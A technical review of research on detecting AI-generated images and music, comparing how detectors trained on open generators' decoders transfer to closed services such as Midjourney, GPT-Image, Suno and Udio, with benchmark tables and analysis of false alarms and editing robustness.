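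Pandey's tests control for image size by pairing each fake with a real photograph, either shrunk or cropped to the same dimensions. The table shows how many fakes from closed generators two detectors caught with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. Both detectors use DINOv3 without fine-tuning it. One was trained on 5,000 photographs and their reconstructions through Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. The other, SimLBR, was trained on 162,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many real ones.

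| Generator | Reconstructions, shrunk photographs | Reconstructions, cropped photographs | SimLBR, shrunk photographs | SimLBR, cropped photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 93.7% | 78.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| DALL-E 3 | 62.6% | 26.1% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Firefly | 98.3% | 90.5% | 41.9% | 36.1% |
| Midjourney v5 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

These detection rates are well below what Liu and colleagues' accuracies imply, and for DALL-E 3 and Midjourney they depend heavily on how the real images were prepared. Liu and colleagues' detector may be better because they fine-tuned DINOv3, but confirming that would require a test with matched image sizes. Pandey's two detectors fail on different generators. Adding their scores raised detection across all nine Synthbuster generators to 95.0% with shrunk photographs and 88.0% with cropped ones, higher than either detector alone.

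### Whether the trace belongs to the exact decoder

This transfer is supposed to happen because generators share components. Pandey tested that explanation without training a detector. An image that came out of a decoder should change very little when passed through the same autoencoder, whereas a photograph should change more. Pandey passed images from each Synthbuster generator through eight autoencoders and measured how much DINOv3's representation of each image changed.

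For Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL, the generator's own decoder detected between 94% and 100% of the fakes at a 5% false positive rate. Nearly identical versions of those decoders detected between 7% and 42%. Stable Diffusion XL's official repository, for example, contains two versions of the autoencoder with slightly different weights. With shrunk photographs, one detected 7% of the fakes and the other 100%. Pandey found the matching version only after the planned test had failed.

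Earlier work supports this. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), which repeats Rajan and colleagues' experiment, found that detectors trained on one VAE work on generators that use it but perform poorly on others. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) attributes a generator's fingerprint to its weights and sampling procedure, and concludes that the fingerprint changes with every release. A company that retrains its decoder may therefore undo the match without changing the decoder's design.

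Liu and colleagues' results fit this account poorly. They trained another detector through HiDream's decoder and tested it on complete HiDream images, where it was 90.5% accurate. The detector trained through Stable Diffusion 2.1's decoder scored 99.2% on HiDream. If an exact decoder match were what mattered, the detector trained through HiDream's decoder should have scored higher. Their detectors probably rely on a more general difference between photographs and reconstructions. That would explain the transfer between groups, but it would also mean that the grouping explains little.

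Of the closed generators, Midjourney seems the most likely to share a component with an open one. Decoder-only training caught nearly all its images in both Rajan's and Guillaro's tests. In Pandey's comparison with shrunk photographs, Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder caught 91% of them, far more than any other autoencoder did. Pandey rightly draws no conclusion about Midjourney's design, because unrelated autoencoders sometimes catch many of a generator's images. For example, in the comparison with cropped photographs, one of Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoders caught 81% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.

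### New decoders and generators without one

Detectors have had mixed results on FLUX.1-dev, which has a new decoder. Its latents have 16 channels, while those of most Stable Diffusion versions have four. Rajan and colleagues' two detectors caught 9.6% and 25.9% of its images. Guillaro and colleagues' decoder-only detector ranked FLUX images well, with an AUC of 0.98, but its accuracy was only 64%. Liu and colleagues report 99.2% on FLUX.1-dev with a decoder from the Stable Diffusion family. For this test they used different real photographs, from the PASCAL VOC collection, and did not match their subjects to those of the fakes, arguing that this would not affect a detector of generator traces.

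DALL-E 3 is a useful test case because the model is closed but its latent space is public. Pandey's detector, trained through a decoder for that space, missed between 37% and 74% of DALL-E 3's images. OpenAI's released decoder didn't help much in the test without training. It caught 34.5% of the images when the photographs were shrunk and 38.0% when they were cropped. Pandey suggests, but hasn't tested, that even the right decoder can't return an image unchanged, because it adds noise at each of its two steps.

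Generators that work directly in pixels, such as DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, have no VAE decoder to imitate, and Rajan and colleagues left them for future work. Pandey's detector caught most DALL-E 2 images but at most 35% of GLIDE's. It can't have relied on traces of a VAE decoder to catch the DALL-E 2 images. According to Pandey, it instead learns how real photographs respond to reconstruction and flags images that respond differently.

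Liu and colleagues meant their denoiser group to cover such generators. But on DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, the detector trained through PixelFlow, which is in that group, did no better than the one trained through Stable Diffusion's decoder.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes a wider comparison with a detector trained on many generators. The two generators that were hardest to detect worked directly in pixels, although the detector still had an AUC of 0.990 on one of them, DALL-E 2. Its AUC was at least 0.999 on every latent diffusion model, including the Midjourney family and DALL-E 3. Two GANs and Google's Imagen 3 are exceptions to this pattern, because the detector also recognised them almost perfectly.

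### Resizing after the last stage

A closed service may enlarge or compress a picture before delivering it, and social networks do so again, so the decoder is no longer the last step to change the pixels. Pandey measured the effect on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Midjourney and Wukong, a Chinese model that uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. A version of the detector that compares each image with its reconstruction caught 97.4% of the unaltered fakes. Its detection rate fell by 24.5 points when the images were enlarged by half, and by 19 points when they were shrunk by a quarter and then JPEG-compressed. SimLBR's rate started at 90.0% and stayed between 87% and 92% throughout.

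A mild blur hurt detection about as much, so a basic photo editor is enough to evade this kind of detector. Training on resized and compressed images recovered part of the loss in the controlled test but did not help on Chameleon, a collection of pictures from the web.

B-Free was more durable. Guillaro and colleagues collected 1,400 copies of real and fake images that had gone viral, and tracked detectors' accuracy on them for 100 days after the first post. Most rival detectors fell below 70% after a day, while B-Free stayed at about 92%. Guillaro and colleagues attribute this to B-Free's heavy augmentation, which includes repainting, scaling and added noise. Liu and colleagues' small detector scored between 97.6% and 99.3% on images from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter, which suggests that fine-tuned detectors can stay accurate on images shared on social media. But the generators behind those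 images are unknown, so the result can't be attributed to any particular decoder.

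## Open-trained image detectors against the commercial generators of 2025 and 2026

Most of the images from closed generators in the tests so far came from Synthbuster, whose newest generators date from 2023, and the teams running the tests had usually built the winning detector. Other groups have since tested unmodified published detectors on a wider range of generators, including those from 2025 and 2026.

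### The gap between open and private generators

Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla, in *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, ran ten published detectors and one of their own, SuSy, on 17 collections of generated images and four of real ones. On average, SuSy and the six best of the others caught 76.6% of images from open generators and 45.2% of images from private ones (DALL-E, Midjourney and Firefly). The detection rate for the easiest private collection, from Midjourney v5, was less than eight points above the rate for the hardest open one, from GLIDE. These rates are probably optimistic, because the team ran each detector at whichever image size had worked best on the same test data.

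Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues see the gap as an argument for open science and warn against ever assuming that a detector will generalise. In the paper's first version, Bernabeu-Perez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024) also recommend combining several detectors, training separate ones for particular generators, and continuing to check them on new data.

Their results include each generator's release year, which allows comparison of open and private generators of the same age. The figures below are averages over the collections from each year.

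| Release year | Open generators | Private generators |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 82.0% (4 collections) | 46.5% (2 collections) |
| 2023 | 76.8% (2 collections) | 44.7% (5 collections) |
| 2024 | 74.0% (2 collections) | none |

Lineage may explain much of this gap. Seven of the nine open collections come from versions of Stable Diffusion, on which the detectors averaged 80%. They averaged 63% on the other two, from GLIDE and FLUX.1-dev. Newness can't explain the gap, since the detectors did better on open generators from 2024 than on private ones from 2022.

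The detectors' training data support this explanation. The 2024 version lists the training sources for five of the published detectors. Three were trained on images from latent diffusion, the open model from which Stable Diffusion descends, and two were trained only on GAN images. The next table compares the five on Synthbuster alone, where every generator received the same prompts and all the fakes are PNG files.

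| Detector | Source of training fakes | Five open generators | Four private generators | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIMD | Latent diffusion | 79.5% | 29.2% | 50 |
| Rine | Latent diffusion and ProGAN | 93.3% | 50.8% | 43 |
| DeFake | Latent diffusion | 70.7% | 61.2% | 9 |
| GramNet | StyleGAN | 84.4% | 73.8% | 11 |
| LGrad | ProGAN | 71.2% | 65.3% | 6 |

The two detectors with the largest gaps had trained on images from a close relative of the open test generators. For the two GAN-trained detectors, the gap is due entirely to DALL-E 3. Without it, both caught a larger share of the images from private generators than of those from open ones. DeFake doesn't fit the pattern, and five detectors are too few to be sure, but much of the 31-point gap seems to come from some detectors having trained on images from the Stable Diffusion family.

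The team's training experiments tested open generators as proxies more directly. They trained the same network on one generator at a time, with MS-COCO photographs as the real images, and measured the share of image patches from the other generators that it detected. Trained on Stable Diffusion XL, the network detected 51% of DALL-E 3 patches and 68% of Midjourney v5 and v6 patches. Trained on Stable Diffusion 1.x, it detected 50% of the DALL-E 3 patches and 40% of the Midjourney ones. A network trained on Midjourney v5 and v6 detected 92% of DALL-E 3 patches, which suggests that one closed service can be a much better proxy for another than an open model is. However, the same person published the DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5 and v6 collections, and both consist of JPEG files, while the Stable Diffusion images are PNGs. Training on a closed service also didn't always work well, since a network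 trained on Midjourney v1 and v2 detected only 31% of DALL-E 3 patches.

A detector's score can depend as much on the image collection as on the generator. DIMD detected none of Synthbuster's DALL-E 3 images but 62% of those in another DALL-E 3 collection. Across the detectors, scores on the two collections differed by 28 points on average.

### Twenty-three detectors out of the box

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. They tested 16 published detection methods, in 23 variants, without retraining. The 12 test datasets contain 2.6 million images from 291 generators, and the larger ones were sampled. Every detector used a threshold of 0.5, as it would if a content moderator downloaded it and had no labelled images for adjusting the threshold.

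The Community Forensics detector did best, with a mean accuracy of 75.0%, and the worst detector scored 37.5%. The paper also gives 78.0% for Community Forensics, apparently because the two figures count different released versions. Ren and colleagues attribute its accuracy partly to its use of an ensemble of five models. But Park and Owens describe it as a single network trained on images from thousands of generators, so the variety of its training data is a more likely reason.

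The average over all detectors was 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 24% on Midjourney v7, 21% on Flux Dev, 19% on Google's Imagen 4 and 18% on Adobe's Firefly v4. Even the Community Forensics detector scored only 35–42% on the newest commercial generators.

An accuracy of 18% probably counts only fakes, meaning that the average detector caught 18 in every 100. A detector that calls everything real would then score 0%. If the test had equal numbers of real and generated images, guessing would give 50% and swapping every verdict would raise the score from 18% to 82%. It would be very odd for the average detector to be so reliably wrong. A detector that caught 18% of fakes and passed 95% of photographs would score (18 + 95)/2 = 56.5% on a balanced test. Ren and colleagues describe their test sets as balanced and never say outright that the figures for individual generators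 leave out real images. However, one detector scored 0.2% on an entire dataset, which is hard to explain if real images were counted.

The overall ranking is harder to interpret for the same reason. False alarms don't lower a detector's score on a dataset that contains only fakes, so a detector that flags images too readily will look better than it is. The published results table also needs checking, because nine detectors have identical scores, to three decimals, on two unrelated datasets, AI-GenBench and a set of images from Google's Nano Banana.

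A detection method's score can depend heavily on its training images. AIDE, for example, has versions with the same architecture but different training data. On a benchmark of 46 mostly recent generators, the version trained on ProGAN images scored 4.7%, and the version trained on images from GenImage's eight generators scored 53.5%.

### FOX and B-Free on the newest generators

The commercial generators have changed again since Ren and colleagues collected their data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* introduced FOX, a lightly fine-tuned version of DINOv3, and compared it with published detectors on 33 generators, including Midjourney v7 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. At a threshold of 0.5, FOX's accuracy was 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 95.3% on Midjourney v5, 79.2% on Midjourney v7 and 76.3% on GPT-Image-2.

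FOX is weak evidence about open proxies, however, because over 99% of its training fakes came from closed models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied 354,256 of the 360,000 fakes, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 supplied another 2,694. The same tests include B-Free, a detector that Guillaro and colleagues trained on fakes from an open generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Accuracy is misleading here because the number of fakes varies by generator. Each generator's images are tested against five sets of 1,000 photographs, one set at a time, each from a different source. There are 1,000 fakes from Midjourney v7 but only 474 from GPT-Image-2, so a detector that called every image real would score 50% on the first and 68% on the second. FOX's 76.3% on GPT-Image-2 is therefore only about 8 points better than calling every image real.

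The share of fakes caught can be worked out from the published figures. FOX was 99.8% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.3, which amounts to four errors in 2,000 images, so it wrongly flagged at most four of every 1,000 photographs. The same photographs appear in every comparison, and nearly all its other errors must be missed fakes. With *n* fakes, accuracy *A* and a share *r* of photographs correctly passed:

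share caught = ((*n* + 1,000) · *A* − 1,000 · *r*) / *n*

For Midjourney v7 this gives (2,000 × 0.792 − 996)/1,000, or about 59%. By the same reasoning, B-Free wrongly flagged at most 2% of the photographs. The percentages in the table are upper limits, and the true rates could be a few points lower.

| Generator | Access | FOX: AUC | FOX: fakes caught | B-Free: AUC | B-Free: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
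| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | open | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Midjourney v5 | closed | 0.998 | 91% | 0.999 | 99% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | closed | 0.990 | 78% | 0.962 | 74% |
| Midjourney v7 | closed | 0.966 | 59% | 0.927 | 56% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | closed | 0.949 | 46% | 0.668 | 22% |
| GPT-Image-2 | closed | 0.907 | 27% | 0.730 | 17% |
| Nano Banana Pro | closed | 0.973 | 63% | 0.967 | 80% |
| Seedream 5.0 | closed | 0.993 | 91% | 0.992 | 94% |
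| Lumina-Image 2.0 | open | 0.996 | 94% | 0.996 | 96% |
| Z-Image Turbo | open | 0.950 | 67% | 0.896 | 53% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | open | 0.536 | 8% | 0.445 | 4% |

B-Free, trained on images from a single open generator from 2022, transferred very well to ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. It failed on OpenAI's two models, where even its ranking of generated against real images was poor. FOX ranked those models' images much better but still missed most of them because its decision threshold was badly set for them. FOX had a similar problem with Firefly, where its AUC was 0.90 but its accuracy was only 58.7%.

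### Closed, or merely new

Being closed could make a generator's images harder to detect only indirectly, either because detector builders have few of them to train on or because the company processes them before delivery. Newness could also explain poor detection, since nobody can have trained a detector on a generator that did not yet exist. The two explanations are easy to confuse because the commercial services in a benchmark are often also its newest generators. Ren and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024, but they do not break these figures down by whether the generators were open or closed.

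Comparing successive versions of one product helps separate the two explanations, because access stays the same while the model changes. Midjourney has always been closed, and the share of its images that B-Free detected fell from 99% for v5 to 56% for v7. B-Free also did worse on newer models in open families. Its AUC fell from 1.000 on Stable Diffusion XL to 0.927 on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.939 on an earlier FLUX model to 0.445 on FLUX.2 Klein. FOX, which was trained on very different data, also did worse on later versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX. This is strong evidence that images from newer models are harder to detect, whether or not the models' weights are public.

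The opposite check compares open and closed generators of the same age. The last eight generators in the table, five closed and three open, all appeared after December 2024. B-Free's AUC ranges from 0.668 to 0.992 on the closed ones and from 0.445 to 0.996 on the open ones, and FOX's scores for the two groups also overlap. FOX was 83.4% accurate on the open Z-Image Turbo, only about four points better than on the closed Midjourney v7. Both detectors did worst on FLUX.2 Klein, which has open weights. Flux Dev, one of the hardest generators in Ren and colleagues' benchmark, also has open weights, although they list it as commercial.

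These results conflict with the same-year comparison by Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues, which found open generators much easier to detect. The most likely reason is that the 2022 and 2023 open generators in that comparison were all versions of Stable Diffusion, and many detectors had been trained on images from Stable Diffusion or a related model. Recent open models are more diverse, so training on Stable Diffusion helps less in detecting them. If this explanation is right, detection depends on whether the training set contains images from a generator sufficiently like the target.

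The comparison is still rough because it covers only eight generators and the images did not all come from the same prompts. Results can also depend heavily on the details of a test. Detectors caught 66% of FLUX.1-dev images on average in Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues' test, but those in Ren and colleagues' test scored 21% on Flux Dev, presumably the same model. Not all recent closed generators were hard to detect in the larger benchmark. If its table is right, more than half of the detectors scored above 80% on images from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

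Closed weights make it harder to get training images after a new generator comes out. When every detector in a laboratory fails on images from FLUX.2 Klein, the laboratory can download the model and generate 100,000 training images within days. For GPT-Image-2, it has to buy the images from OpenAI and accept the company's terms.

### Training on images from closed services

The obvious remedy is to add some of the closed service's own output to the training set. The FOX tests compare B-Free trained on open-generator images with a version retrained on FOX's training set of mostly closed-generator images. Retraining raised B-Free's mean AUC on the five recent closed generators in the table from 0.857 to 0.890.

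The whole gain came from OpenAI's models. B-Free's AUC rose from 0.668 to 0.832 on GPT-Image-1.5 and from 0.730 to 0.789 on GPT-Image-2, perhaps because the new training set included images from their predecessor, GPT-Image-1. On Nano Banana Pro, the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.929, even though nearly all the new training fakes came from an earlier Google model. Training on images from one version of a service may therefore do little to help a detector recognize images from a later one. The new training data may also have helped less because most of the fakes in it were edited photographs, whereas the test images were generated from scratch.

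*Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the remedy with only one, five or ten images from each new generator. Its detector, also called Fleet, first trains on 144,000 images using two open generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Fleet also builds on DINOv3. It passes each image's features through eight parallel branches, and the fine detail in the image determines how much weight each branch gets. During the first stage of training, some branches come to respond mainly to generated images and others to everything else. A realistic image from an unfamiliar generator tends to activate the wrong ones. The adaptation stage penalises this with the loss

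L_avoid = mean(**α**_fake · **μ**_non-AI) + mean(**α**_non-AI · **μ**_AI)

Here **α** is the list of eight weights for an image in the small new sample, and **μ** is the average of these lists over the non-AI or AI images in the original training set. The first term is large when a new fake activates the branches that normally respond to non-AI images, so reducing it pushes the fake towards the other branches. Two more terms train the detector to classify the new images and to keep its treatment of 1,000 old ones stable. Adapting to one generator took about half an hour on eight consumer graphics cards.

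Wang and colleagues tested Fleet on Treasure, a benchmark they built from 64 generators, 20 of them closed. Its non-AI images include posters and illustrations as well as photographs. They compared Fleet with PLM, the best detector that saw no images from the new generators, and FSD, an earlier method that adapts to small samples.

| Detector | Images from each new generator | Fakes caught | Non-AI images wrongly flagged |
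|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | 0 | 76.6% | 0.2% |
| FSD | 10 | 68.3% | 16.6% |
| Fleet | 1 | 76.1% | 2.1% |
| Fleet | 5 | 84.2% | 2.5% |
| Fleet | 10 | 88.2% | 3.0% |

The gains were largest where detection had failed. Wang and colleagues report that ten images raised detection of ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 from 20.4% to 73.1%. One older detector caught as few as 0.12% of images from Nano Banana Pro. Adapting Fleet to a new generator also did little to reduce its accuracy on earlier data. After adapting to five generators in turn, it was still 99.8% accurate on the original kind of training data, and its accuracy on GPT-4o was slightly higher than it had been just after adapting to that model.

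Most of the benefit seems to come from the images rather than Fleet's design. On eight generators that were hard to detect without adaptation, an ordinary fine-tuned DINOv3, using the same older images as a safeguard, averaged 91.4% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for Fleet. People using other detectors could probably get much of the improvement with similarly simple fine-tuning.

Ten high-quality images cost less than two dollars even at the launch price of gpt-image-1. But the ten adaptation images for each generator come from the same collection as the test images. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect that collection's image size, file format or subject matter, and an adapted detector could do worse on images from the same service that other people have made, cropped and reposted.

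If a detector already ranks images well, an auditor could also use a small sample just to move the threshold. Setting the threshold at the lowest score among ten images from the service will catch, on average, 10/11, or 91%, of further images of the same kind. The number of false alarms depends on how much the scores of real and fake images overlap. This might make FOX usable on Midjourney v7, where its AUC is 0.966. It can't help on FLUX.2 Klein, where both FOX and B-Free rank images no better than chance.

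### What a low detection rate does to the flags

A detector that misses most fakes might still be useful if its positive verdicts can be trusted, which depends on its false alarm rate and on how common fakes are. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are generated, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the 9,000 real ones. It then raises 450 false alarms, regardless of how many fakes it catches.

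| Detection rate | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Fakes among unflagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 300 | 450 | 40% | 7.6% |

A detector that catches 95% of the fakes from an old open generator may catch only 30% of those from a new commercial service. If 10% of the images it checks are generated, most of the images it flags will then be real, even though it flags real images at the same rate as before. Passing the check also becomes very weak evidence that an image is real, since it lowers the chance that the image was generated only from 10% to 7.6%.

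A very low false alarm rate makes a detector's flags more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of fakes the detector misses. FOX wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of photographs in its tests. If all 1,000 fakes came from GPT-Image-2, FOX would catch about 270 and miss about 730. It would raise at most 36 false alarms, so at least 88% of its flags would be right. This assumes that the platform's real images are as easy to classify as the test photographs, which may be too optimistic. When Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues tested a set of detectors on real pictures, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 22% of those the team had gathered from Reddit and Flickr, a higher rate than on standard photo collections.

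In the same calculation, at its average rates on Treasure, Fleet adapted with ten images would catch 882 of the 1,000 fakes and raise about 266 false alarms, so 77% of its flags would be right. PLM, with no new images, would catch 766 and raise 18 false alarms, so 98% of its flags would be right. Fleet would catch 116 more fakes but wrongly flag about 250 more real images, which makes PLM the better choice if each flag accuses somebody of deception. A stricter threshold would probably improve Fleet's balance between fakes caught and false alarms, since it ranks images better than PLM does, with a mean average precision of 0.957 against 0.904. To choose that threshold well, the platform would need a sample of its own real images as well as fakes from the service.

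## AI music: detecting Suno and Udio from open audio codecs

Suno and Udio are closed services that turn a text prompt into a complete song. Researchers at the music-streaming company Deezer wanted to recognise such songs among uploaded tracks. Much as in the decoder-only image studies, they first passed real recordings through open decoders and trained a detector on the results. A second study explained why decoders leave traces in sound.

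### Nine reconstructions of every track

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) aimed to recognise a music generator's decoder while ignoring the music itself. In recent generators, the decoder usually belongs to a neural audio codec, which consists of a trained encoder that compresses a recording and a trained decoder that reconstructs it.

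They could use only the codecs whose weights they could obtain. Suno's Chirp and Riffusion v3 were closed, and Google had not released SoundStream, the codec behind many of its music models. That left four open systems:

- Encodec, the codec in Meta's MusicGen, at three bitrates
- DAC, the codec in the music generator VampNet, at three bitrates
- the decoder of Musika, an open music generator
- GriffinMel, the team's name for an older method used in the first version of Riffusion, at two settings

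The team passed 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive (FMA) through all nine configurations and saved each reconstruction at the original's bitrate, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a genre or a file format. They then trained a small convolutional network on random 0.8-second snippets. It reached 99.8% accuracy with the strength of each frequency over time as input, and 95.2% with the raw waveform.

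The study also tested the detector on machine-composed music, using 2,500 snippets cut from 50 tracks generated with MusicGen. The detector recognised 99.9% of them. But MusicGen uses Encodec, which was in the training data, so this test shows only that a detector trained on reconstructions can recognise fully generated music from the same codec. The study did not test the detector on Suno or Udio.

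### Why "real" is the default answer

Afchar and colleagues then retrained the detector on one configuration at a time and tested it on the other eight. It transferred well within a codec family. For example, a detector trained on Encodec at 24 kilobits per second also recognised Encodec at 6 and 3. Detection rates across families were almost always close to zero.

Ordinary editing had a similar effect. The table gives the share of reconstructions that the full detector caught after each change, averaged over each codec's settings, and the share of real tracks it correctly identified as real.

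| Change | Encodec | DAC | GriffinMel | Musika | Real tracks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Time stretch, up to 20% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 99.4% |
| Pitch shift, up to 2 semitones | 1.2% | 2.3% | 98.4% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| White noise | 30.7% | 52.9% | 15.7% | 16.9% | 99.9% |
| MP3, 64 kbit/s | 30.4% | 54.2% | 66.9% | 49.4% | 99.3% |
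| AAC, 64 kbit/s | 6.0% | 4.6% | 41.8% | 40.7% | 99.7% |
| Opus, 64 kbit/s | 12.4% | 8.6% | 72.6% | 63.4% | 99.5% |

In Afchar and colleagues' pitch-shift test, the detector caught only about a third of the reconstructions, and almost none from the two modern codecs. The reported overall accuracy of 66.6% overstates how usable the detector is, because real tracks make up half the weight of that figure.

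The detector classified nearly everything as real. If it had only become uncertain, its output would have been closer to guessing, and it would have flagged real tracks too. The likely reason is that real music varies widely, while each decoder leaves a narrow and consistent trace. The easiest solution during training is to learn the nine traces and label audio "real" when none of them is present. A pitch shift moves the trace, and an unfamiliar codec leaves a different one, so in both cases the detector confidently and wrongly labels the audio "real".

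The detector tends to err by labelling AI songs as human. This is fairly acceptable for a streaming service, because the detector rarely flags a musician's work as AI-generated, but it is a problem in a proxy experiment. If Suno's decoder had resembled none of the four open ones, the detector would have labelled Suno's songs as human, and nothing in its output would have indicated the error.

Detection can sometimes transfer between families. *MusicDET* (2026) repeats the reconstruction test with a different detector, which recognised GriffinMel after training on Encodec but didn't recognise Encodec after training on GriffinMel. It attributes the asymmetry to Encodec's more faithful reconstructions. Afchar and colleagues also found that further training on an edit or a new decoder reliably restored accuracy, but training on a new decoder requires access to it or its output.

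### How upsampling copies the spectrum

The follow-up, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by the same three researchers and Kamil Akesbi, explains where the traces come from. A decoder turns a sequence with few values per second into audio with 44,100 or 48,000. Many decoders do this with transposed convolutions. A transposed convolution with stride *k* inserts *k* − 1 zeros after each value, which raises the rate from *f* to *k* · *f* values per second, then smooths the result with a short learned filter.

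Let xₘ be the input values. The spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency ξ in the sequence, is

X(ξ) = Σ xₘ · e^(−2πi · ξ · m / f)

Raising ξ by *f* multiplies each term by e^(−2πi · m), which equals 1 for every whole number *m*, so the spectrum repeats every *f* hertz. The repeats normally don't matter, because a sequence with *f* values per second can represent frequencies only up to *f*/2. The inserted zeros add nothing to the sum, so the spectrum doesn't change, but they raise the limit to *k* · *f*/2. The copies of the spectrum between the old limit and the new one are now part of the sound.

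Inside a network, the strongest frequency component is usually the one at 0 Hz, which is the average of the values. The constants that layers add and the functions that remove negative values push this average away from zero. Copies of the 0 Hz component appear as narrow peaks at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on, up to the new limit, for a total of ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks.

Take *k* = 4 and *f* = 11,025 Hz. The output has 44,100 values per second and can represent frequencies up to 22,050 Hz, so there are ⌊4/2⌋ + 1 = 3 peaks, at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 Hz. A constant input confirms this. The sequence 1, 1, 1, … becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, and the *n*th value of that sequence is

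1/4 + 1/2 · cos(πn/2) + 1/4 · cos(πn)

The first term is constant, the second is a tone at 11,025 Hz and the third a tone at 22,050 Hz.

The learned filter could remove the peaks, for example by adding up four neighbouring values, which would turn the pulses back into a constant. But these filters contain only a few numbers, so their effect varies gradually across the spectrum, and they are unlikely to remove several narrow peaks unless training finds that exact solution. The paper also extends the result to layers that fill the gaps by linear interpolation instead of with zeros. This seems unjustified, because interpolating between equal values gives the same value and creates no peaks.

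Each further layer copies the peaks of the one before. Encodec's strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2 multiply to 320, which gives 161 peaks, spaced 150 Hz apart in its 48 kHz version. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018) had already reported sharp peaks in WaveGAN, an early sound generator, at multiples of 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, which match the rates of its layers.

The derivation uses the strides but not the weights or the training data, so separately trained copies of a decoder should have peaks in the same places. The Deezer team tested this by training DAC four times, twice on FMA with different random starting points and once on each of two other music collections. The peaks were in the same places every time and differed only slightly in height. This is encouraging for anyone using a proxy, because a company could retrain its decoder from scratch without moving the peaks. In Pandey's image experiments,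 by contrast, a small change to a decoder's weights was often enough to break the match.

It also explains the earlier results. A codec family uses the same strides at every bitrate setting, while different families usually use different strides. A pitch shift moves every peak.

### What the closed services had to supply

The new detector is much simpler than the first. It averages the spectrum over a track so that the melody blurs out, subtracts the smooth background, and passes the remaining peaks to a logistic regression with about 10,000 weights. On reconstructions from DAC, Encodec and Musika, it was at least 99.7% accurate, about the same as the convolutional network.

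For Suno and Udio, the researchers used SONICS, a public collection of songs from both services. Suno's output had clear peaks, while Udio's pattern was fuzzier, though the detector still recognised the songs. The researchers couldn't inspect either model, so they could show that the output had peaks but not that particular layers caused them.

They trained this detector on songs from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, the version of Udio that makes 130-second tracks, and used no training data from the open codecs. It caught every test song from those two versions. Among versions it hadn't trained on, it caught every song from Suno v3 and 99.9% from Suno v2, but only 39.8% from Udio 32. The team suspects that Udio changed its architecture between Udio 32 and Udio 130.

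SONICS doesn't distribute its real songs, so the team used FMA tracks instead and lost the careful matching of the first study. A detector could have learned some difference in how the two collections were prepared. But most of the Udio 32 files were classified as real even though they also came from SONICS, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation.

The researchers therefore used the open codecs, which they could inspect, to confirm that peaks appear where the formula predicts and to design a measurement that isolates those peaks. They still had to get the positions of Suno's peaks from Suno's songs. For speech, *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) goes further by calculating where to look from the published designs of open decoders, but this also depends on the target having a similar design.

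Neither Deezer study reports training a detector on open reconstructions alone and testing it on Suno, which would settle how well the proxies can substitute for Suno's own output. The indirect evidence is mixed. The first version of the earlier study, *Detecting Music Deepfakes Is Easy but Actually Hard* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2024), lists Suno v2 as using Encodec. If that is right, and Suno kept similar layers through v3.5, a detector trained on Encodec might have caught much of Suno's output. But when the team trained a separate detector for each generator, the Suno detector relied on peaks in different places from those the Encodec detector used.

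### Leaving one service out

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing experiment in *MUSEBENCH*. They collected about 179,000 songs from seven open generators and three closed ones (Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria RealTime), along with about 20,000 human recordings. They retrained nine detectors, including Deezer's peak method, leaving out one generator each time, then tested the detectors on the omitted generator.

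The table shows the share of each left-out generator's songs that three of the detectors caught. ResNet18 and AST are general-purpose networks applied to spectrograms. For the last row, the team trained the detectors on all ten generators and tested them on 8,672 human recordings uploaded to FMA before 2010.

| Left-out generator | Access | Deezer's method | ResNet18 | AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
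| MAGNeT | open | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MusicGen | open | 96.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| AudioLDM2 | open | 84.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Stable Audio Open | open | 7.3% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Riffusion | open | 3.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Suno | closed | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Udio | closed | 38.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
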